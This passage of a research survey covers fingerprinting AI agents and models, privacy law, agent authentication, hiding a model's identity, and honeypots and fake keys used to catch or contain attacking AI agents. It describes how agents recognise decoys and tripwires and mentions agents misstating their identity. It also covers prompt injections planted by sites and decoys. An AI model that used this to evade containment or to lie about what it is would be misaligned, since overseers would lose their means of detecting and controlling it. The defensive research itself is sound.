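*LLMs Have Rhythm* (2025) uses the time gaps between tokens to identify the model. The researchers trained a neural network on these gaps and report that the method remained effective on a local network, over a remote connection and through an encrypted VPN tunnel.

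Differences in model speed can remain detectable after replies cross a network. If one model writes 50 tokens a second and another writes 80, a 200-token reply takes 4 seconds from the first and 2.5 from the second. Network delays that vary by a few hundredths of a second would not hide that difference. A busy server could hide it by slowing the faster model down, so the timing depends on both the model and its server.

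The website an agent visits usually can't use this method, because the model's replies go to the harness and the website can observe only the actions that follow.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), which *Known By Their Actions* discusses, uses the traffic created by agents' tools to infer which application is running, what it is doing and some characteristics of its user. This information can be more sensitive than the model's name. Just knowing that someone uses a single-purpose application, such as one that answers medical questions, may reveal something about them.

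### From an agent to a person

A model and product are usually far too common to identify a person. To measure how much they reveal, suppose a website can distinguish 14 models and 7 products. That gives at most 98 combinations. If all of them are equally common, learning the combination provides

$$\log_2(14 \times 7) = \log_2 98 \approx 6.6 \text{ bits}$$

of information. Each bit halves the number of people who fit. Singling out one person in a million takes

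$$\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9 \text{ bits}.$$

If a million users were spread evenly over the 98 combinations, about 10,200 would share each one. In practice, knowing a user's combination would give less information on average, because some products run only certain models and some combinations are much more popular than others.

The danger comes from combining the fingerprint with other data. Suppose the visitor's internet address points to a town where one in a thousand of the users live, and one in ten of those users have the same browser language setting. If these facts are independent of each other and of the agent, they add another 13.3 bits, and the expected number of people who match all three falls to about one. An unusual agent setup could also help a website recognize a returning visitor who has deleted their cookies.

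The website often doesn't need this inference. Fayolle and colleagues point out that an extension such as Claude for Chrome can inherit the cookies in the user's browser, and that ChatGPT Agent, Skyvern and OpenClaw keep cookies between sessions. If the agent is logged in to the user's account, the website can tell whose agent it is. The fingerprint then also shows which agent that person uses, and perhaps when they hand tasks to it.

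Cloud agents can give their users some anonymity because they look so similar to one another. ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores and a 1280 by 960 screen in tests by Wang and colleagues and by Fayolle and colleagues. By contrast, the 56 students' own computers produced 57 different browser fingerprints, and an agent running on one of those computers could expose much of the same information. *A Whole New World* (2025) also describes agents' fingerprints as much more uniform than people's. However, a cloud agent's provider can see the browsing.

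Browsing habits may identify people too. Kang and colleagues cite a two-year study of 150,000 users by Crichton and colleagues, which found that users lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a session. An agent replaces a person's typing and mouse movements with its own, but the person still chooses its tasks, so some of their habits could remain visible. None of the agent studies tested this.

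### Different pages for different visitors

Besides prompt injections aimed at a specific model, *Known By Their Actions* describes two other ways a website could exploit knowing which model a visiting agent uses, but it tests neither.

A website that can tell which model an agent is using could waste the user's money. It could give an expensive model confusing navigation, repeated content or puzzles that make it reason at length, while giving everyone else the normal page. The user would pay for the extra tokens and would find this hard to notice if the agent eventually finished its task.

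A website could also treat models unequally, for example by refusing a competitor's model or giving one model misleading information about a product. To detect this, an auditor would have to visit the site with several models and compare the pages. The auditor would also have to repeat each visit, because websites change their pages for many ordinary reasons.

Websites can reasonably treat some automated visitors differently from others. For example, Fayolle and colleagues note that a website may want to let an agent book a train ticket but block programs that copy its content. Websites can also use the same identification methods to discriminate unfairly.

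Mistakes would affect people as well as agents. A website that wrongly classed 0.1% of human visits as agents would misclassify 1,000 visits in every million. Someone who fills in forms with a password manager may produce no keystrokes, and someone who navigates by keyboard may never move the mouse. Wang and colleagues' human participants were all undergraduates, so their results don't show how often the classifier would mistake users of assistive technology for agents.

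### What data-protection law covers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. Its preamble lists internet addresses and cookie identifiers among data that can help identify someone when combined with other information. The name of a model used by thousands of people would not normally identify anyone. But if a website stores the model's name with an account or a distinctive device fingerprint, the name becomes part of the user's personal data, and the website needs a legal basis for using it.

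A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, generally requires a website to get consent before it stores or reads information on a user's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. EU data-protection authorities concluded in 2014 that this rule can cover device fingerprinting as well as cookies. The rule can apply even if the information doesn't identify anyone. Darous calls fingerprinting with scripts "more intrusive" than reading connection data and notes that it can identify a user almost uniquely.

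California's privacy law also covers persistent identifiers that can be used to recognize a consumer or device over time, including probabilistic ones, so a website can't avoid the law just because its identification of a visitor is uncertain.

It is unclear how these rules apply to agents. If an agent runs in the cloud, the script reads properties of the provider's machine, which may not count as the user's device. If the agent clicks "accept" on a cookie banner, the user may not have given informed consent, especially if they never saw the banner. A website could argue that it has to fingerprint visitors to keep out abusive bots, but this justifies a brief security check better than it justifies keeping a profile of which models a customer uses.

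Decoy servers raise similar problems because their logs can contain information about people who never chose to visit them. An IP address in an attack log may belong to someone whose computer was hijacked. A programmer's session, like the one that reached a decoy listed as a free AI service, could leave a customer's records or a working password in the log.

The researchers who built test websites for agents took some precautions. Fayolle and colleagues used a random domain name so that people would be unlikely to find the site. Kang and colleagues had participants use the researchers' laptop, which kept the participants' IP addresses out of the logs. Wang and colleagues hashed their participants' addresses, replacing each one with a code computed from it. Hashing gives limited protection unless the calculation includes a secret key, because IPv4, the older internet standard, has only about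 4.3 billion addresses. Anyone who obtained the codes could compute the code for every address and look for matches.

### Agents that identify themselves

Websites would have less need to fingerprint agents if agents identified themselves. A name in a request header is easy to fake, so a system called Web Bot Auth uses digital signatures. The agent's operator signs part of each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against the operator's registered public key. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent signs its requests this way.

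A valid signature is much better evidence of the operator's identity than a fingerprint, and the website can check it without recording anyone's typing. If all of an operator's agents share one key, the signature doesn't distinguish between the operator's users. But the signature makes unequal treatment easier, because the website learns the product's name with almost no effort.

Request signing is voluntary, so it can't identify an agent whose operator wants to hide. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern among the products that did not sign their requests. An unsigned request could come from a person, an ordinary script or any of these agents.

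A signature also doesn't show that a language model took part, because the operator could use the same key to sign requests from a simple script. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) propose checking directly for a model's participation. They are concerned about services built for agents, where scripts could submit junk in bulk without the cost of running a model.

One test works like a CAPTCHA for language models. The website fills a template with randomly chosen facts to create a report of several hundred words, then asks the visitor a question about it. The website can calculate the answer from those facts, but the visitor has to understand the report.

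Eight models answered 96.5% of the challenges correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens. Two simple scripts answered 21% and 4%. The better script's 21% is high enough to matter if the website allows retries. With five independent challenges, it would have a

$$1 - 0.79^5 \approx 69\%$$

chance of passing at least one. Requiring two correct answers in a row would cut its success rate to about 4%, while a model with the average accuracy would still pass 93% of the time. This would double the cost for legitimate agents.

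Xu and Li also tried to distinguish people, scripts and agents without a challenge, using browser properties and behavior. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on shopping tasks excluded from their training. All four classified every human visit correctly, but those visits came from only four people. Two misclassified about 13% of script visits as agent visits. Some of the test scripts used agent software such as Browser Use without a language model.

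Neither method identifies the model or product, so a website can use them to admit agents in general without favoring any one company's agents. They also don't show that the agent has good intentions, since an attacker can pay for a model too. A visitor can also have a model solve one challenge, then let a script make thousands of requests. Xu and Li therefore recommend limiting how long each pass lasts and what it allows.

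## Can models and decoys hide what they are?

Some operators sign their agents' requests so that websites will recognize them, but others want to hide what they run. A company may wish to conceal which model its chatbot uses, and a defender needs attackers to mistake a honeypot for a real server. Neither can hide completely. A service can distort its answers to known fingerprinting questions, but distorting its answers to ordinary requests would make it less useful. A honeypot can fool an agent that has only a general warning about decoys, but well-known honeypots rarely fool an agent that knows what to look for.

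### Replacing the replies that identify a model

Pasquini and colleagues tested a defense against their own tool, LLMmap. A filter checks each reply, before the user receives it, for the name of a model or its developer, or for a stock refusal such as "I cannot provide". LLMmap's most informative questions were identity questions and harmful requests, which tend to produce such replies. Checking the replies worked better than checking the questions, presumably because an attacker can reword a question but can't control how the model words its refusal.

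When the filter finds a match, it replaces the reply. One version of the defense always returns "I cannot answer that," and the other returns an answer from a randomly chosen model. Both cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. The random model's answers lowered accuracy more than the stock sentence did, because they point the classifier toward a specific wrong model.

The defense worked only against the questions it was designed for. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced the identity questions and harmful requests with questions from LLMmap's other groups, accuracy returned to about its original level. An operator could extend the filter to those groups, but would need more complex ways to detect them.

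A filter that blocked every odd question would still let through ordinary ones, which can also identify a model. The sets of 30 everyday requests that reached 90% accuracy came from Stanford Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 tasks such as rewriting a sentence or finding synonyms. An attacker can draw a new set at random and train the classifier on it, so the operator has no list of suspicious questions to block. AdaptPrint writes its requests to suit each service, and they also passed nearly all the topic filters that stopped LLMmap. The operator can limit how many requests each visitor makes, but a limit low enough to stop someone who needs 30 would also affect many customers.

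### What users lose

Filtering replies for company names would block useful answers. A shopping assistant that withheld every reply containing "Google" or "Microsoft" couldn't help anyone choose a phone or a laptop. Blocking the mild ethical questions would be worse, since the model could no longer tell a user that racism is wrong or that climate change is real. Pasquini and colleagues point out that developers train models to give such answers, so the defense would undo part of that training.

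Using a random model's reply adds a safety problem, because the filter acts when the first model has refused a request, and the substitute might not refuse it. The stock sentence avoids this risk.

An operator could instead have a second model rewrite every reply. But Sun and colleagues' classifier still worked well after they retrained it on paraphrases, and an attacker could do the same. Rewriting would also cost the operator money, make users wait longer, and risk introducing errors into correct answers.

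A language model is harder to disguise than an operating system. Operating system makers could agree on one order for the optional fields in a packet without making anyone's computer work worse. A language model's fingerprint is the way it answers, which is also what customers pay for. Pasquini and colleagues therefore doubt that any practical defense could fully conceal a model.

That conclusion applies to well-prepared attackers, and less thorough ones may still fail. LLMmap failed on most of the services that Li and colleagues simulated, even though none was designed to hide its model. An ordinary system prompt may therefore protect a model's identity against a fixed set of questions better than the operator realizes, though it gave much less protection against AdaptPrint.

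*HoneyRoute* (2026) studies a gateway that sends suspicious requests to a decoy model and all other requests to the real one. The decoy has to resemble the real model, but it should also help the operator trace the attacker. These aims conflict because putting bait in every reply helps with tracing but makes the decoy less convincing. Adding bait to only some replies, in the real model's style, restores some of the resemblance. The operator can also record the session without adding bait, but then learns only what the attacker chooses to reveal.

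### How convincing a generated decoy is

A decoy that runs real software avoids the weaknesses of prewritten replies, but an intruder might take that software over. A decoy can instead use a language model to improvise replies, with no real system behind it. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such decoys deceive AI agents.

The experiment used 16 small web applications. The decoy's model received a technical description of one application and wrote a reply to each request. The attacking agents received the same description and a goal, such as changing an administrator's password or deleting a database table, along with instructions to report any honeypot they detected and leave. The agents also attacked real versions of the applications, which showed whether they could hack them and how often they mistook one for a decoy.

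Agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to the generated decoys and 30.7 to simple rule-based ones. On average, they recognized 24% of the generated decoys and a far larger share of the rule-based ones. Gemini CLI flagged decoys most often, but it flagged real applications at a similarly high rate, so its flags were weak evidence that an application was a decoy.

A more capable model did not clearly make a better decoy. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, deceived agents well even though its replies passed only 76.2% of the tests that a working application should pass, compared with 97.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. An attacker targeting one weakness may never try the functions that the decoy gets wrong.

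Vero and colleagues also gave the decoys' models extra instructions. The table averages the results over all the agents and decoys.

| Instruction to the decoy's model | Requests per attack | Recognized as a honeypot | Functional tests passed | Attacker's cost divided by decoy's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the application | 78.5 | 24% | 84% | 3.5 |
| Also try a prompt injection if the visitor seems to be an AI agent | 49.1 | 50% | 62% | 4.6 |
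| Also convince the visitor that the application can't be hacked | 101.9 | 45% | 84% | 3.4 |

The injections often failed and gave the decoy away, as in the *Say Shibboleth* experiments. The models also inserted them into replies to harmless test requests, so a legitimate program that contacted the decoy might have received one. Trying to discourage the attacker kept agents busy for longer but nearly doubled the share that recognized the decoy.

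Generated replies are slow. The median wait ranged from 3.3 seconds with Gemini 3 Flash to 13.7 seconds with Claude Haiku 4.5, and agents repeatedly mentioned delays when they reported a honeypot. But speeding up the decoy did not make it more convincing in a separate test against Gemini CLI. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with a faster model cut the delay from 2.5 seconds to 0.6, and recognition of the decoy rose from 38% to 50%. Reusing stored replies cut the delay to 0.2 seconds, and recognition rose to 79%.

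These results probably overstate somewhat how well the decoys hide. The attackers ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken, and had no instructions on how to recognize a honeypot. In *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), an attacking agent recognized open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when it was told what to look for and in 19% when it wasn't. A custom-made decoy has no published list of flaws, so the same advice might help less against it.

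### How many keys should be fake?

An intruder may use a suspicious key if the likely gain outweighs the risk. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) models a defender who mixes fake keys with real ones and an intruder who can pay to check a key before using it.

In an invented example, a real key is worth 10 to the intruder, and using a fake one costs them 30 because it exposes them. If a share $p$ of the keys are fake, the average gain from using one unchecked is

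$$10(1-p) - 30p = 10 - 40p.$$

This is zero when 25% of the keys are fake, so the intruder is willing to use a key as long as the share of fakes is no higher than that. A defender who mainly wants to catch intruders would choose exactly 25%, the largest share at which intruders are still willing to use a key.

Suppose the intruder can also buy a perfect test that doesn't set off an alarm. They would then use only the real keys, for an average gain of $10(1-p)$ before paying for the test. The test is worth the difference between this and what they would gain without it:

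$$V(p) = \begin{cases} 30p & \text{if } p \le 25\% \\ 10(1-p) & \text{if } p \ge 25\%. \end{cases}$$

The test helps the intruder avoid an occasional serious mistake when few of the keys are fake, and find the few real keys when there are so many fakes that they would otherwise leave the whole collection alone.

| Share of fakes | Average gain without the test | Average gain with a free test | Value of the test |
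|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 25% | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The test is most valuable to the intruder at 25%, so the mix that is best for the defender also gives the intruder the strongest reason to check. Gans proves that this holds for any informative private test, even an unreliable one.

If the test costs more than 7.5, the intruder won't buy it and the defender can keep the mix at 25% fakes. If it costs 3, an intruder facing that mix would check every key and never use a fake. The defender can make checking unprofitable by reducing the share of fakes to 10%. The intruder then uses keys unchecked and gains 6 on average instead of nothing, so the test's availability helps the intruder even if they never buy it.

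This can make a defender's alarm count misleading. Suppose a company has 90 real keys and 60 fake ones, and intruders can't afford the test. The company stores all the real keys with 30 of the fakes and puts the other 30 fakes somewhere intruders have learned to avoid. If intruders eventually use every key in the main store, they set off 30 alarms and misuse 90 real keys. Once the test costs only 3, the company can keep just 10 fakes in the main store. Alarms then fall from 30 to 10, and someone who watched only the alarms would think attacks had fallen by two-thirds, but intruders still misuse 90 real keys.

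Keeping the main store tempting makes sense only if catching an intruder is worth more than nine times the loss of a real key, because intruders now use nine real keys for every fake. If the test costs 1, the ratio rises to 29. At some point the defender does better to use the fakes to deter intruders. If the test costs 3, a store in which at least 70% of the keys are fake is not worth an intruder's while to use or test. The company's 60 fakes could protect about 25 real keys this way, but the remaining real keys would have no fakes among them.

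The model assumes that the intruder knows the share of fakes and has something to lose. An attacker who runs hundreds of agents through hijacked computers may care little about exposing one of them. Their loss from a fake key would then be much smaller than 30, so they would tolerate a larger share of fakes without checking.

*WiP* (2024), a paper on combining several kinds of deception, describes an older experiment with people that gives a rough comparison. Students played bankers who could earn a larger commission by improperly sending customers to a private lender. When 20% of the loan applications were fake, the fakes exposed all the improper referrals. The students presumably had no easy way to tell whether an application was fake, and Gans's defender does best in that situation.

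A defender can try to make fake credentials harder to tell from real ones. According to *PHANTOM*, fakes made from a template have the right format but lack details specific to the organization, and a skilled attacker who has studied the organization will notice. Tailoring each fake takes more work, and so does keeping it plausible as the organization changes.

### What wears out

Fingerprinting questions become less useful once a dishonest provider can recognize them, but the method stays useful longer because an auditor can choose new questions for each test.

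Stored signatures also go out of date. Pasquini and colleagues expect a model to be missing from an open-set database only briefly after its release, until someone adds it. But developers release models so often that the database probably always lacks at least one.

Old signatures are still somewhat useful because people can keep running a downloaded model for years after its developer has replaced it. The names of retired commercial models are also useful, because agents that misstate their identity often give one of them.

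Decoys lose their effectiveness more unevenly. When researchers publish a way to recognize a honeypot, its maintainers can fix the flaw, but each operator still has to install the new version. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet scan that found 7,605 honeypots, 27% of which had not been updated for at least 31 months. A published flaw can therefore expose some decoys for years after maintainers fix it.

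This kind of neglect is one reason decoys have never become standard. In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, Zeltser (2026) argues that their future depends on how much attention security teams can spare, and suggests adding decoys to projects that teams are already working on, such as managing passwords or deploying AI agents.

The running costs can be low. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a median of $2.02 to plan the decoys for one application and $1.76 per attack for the model that responds to the intruder in one of its experiments. The system also needs an isolated copy of the application, which someone has to maintain.

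Traps that rely on a model's safety restrictions could stop working if attackers switch to models without them. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, shares Heckel's doubt about these traps and expects more attackers to run unrestricted models on their own computers.

### Should researchers publish these methods?

Pasquini and colleagues released LLMmap's code, arguing that its value to developers looking for weaknesses outweighs its value to attackers. They tested it only on applications they controlled, and they ask users to get permission from an application's owner. An attacker will ignore that request, and a customer auditing a reseller has a good reason not to ask, because a reseller that knew about the test could serve the genuine model until it was over.

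Publishing the methods also lets outsiders check the developers' figures, as Li and colleagues did for LLMmap and Choudhary and colleagues did for DataSentinel. If the methods had been kept secret, customers would have had only the original, more favorable results.

The case for secrecy is stronger for flaws in particular honeypots. Cordeiro and colleagues compared two groups of agents that differed only in their prompts, so an attacker can use the published information immediately by pasting it into an agent's instructions. Repairs take much longer. Cordeiro and colleagues also found ways to disable some honeypots or corrupt the information they report, and told the maintainers before submitting the paper. This gave the maintainers time to prepare fixes, but it can't protect operators who don't install them.

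Researchers can often publish how a method works and how accurate it is, as long as operators hide which keys are fake and what their decoy tools are called, and auditors hide their next set of questions. Anthropic took this approach on December 3, 2026, when it openly described how to contain agents by combining honeytokens with "inference hooks". An attacker who reads the description still has to work out which of a company's keys are fake. In Gans's model, fakes can work even though the intruder knows that they exist and how common they are.

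Announcing that decoys exist might discourage attacks. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a study of 130 professional security testers in which those who were told that deception might be present made less progress, even when they couldn't identify the decoys. Gans has argued informally that AI agents will also become more cautious. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) quotes that argument but warns that uncertainty about whether a tripwire exists doesn't generally have the same effect as a known average risk.

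*Honeyval* provides some evidence on agents, and it doesn't show the same effect as in people. Vero and colleagues tested agents on real applications with a known weakness, warning only some of them that they might be facing a honeypot. The warning lowered Gemini CLI's success rate from 91.2% to 88.8% but raised Claude Code's from 92.5% to 98.8%. However, the agents could leave when they suspected a decoy and lost nothing by interacting with one, so the experiment did not test whether fear of exposure would make an attacker hold back.
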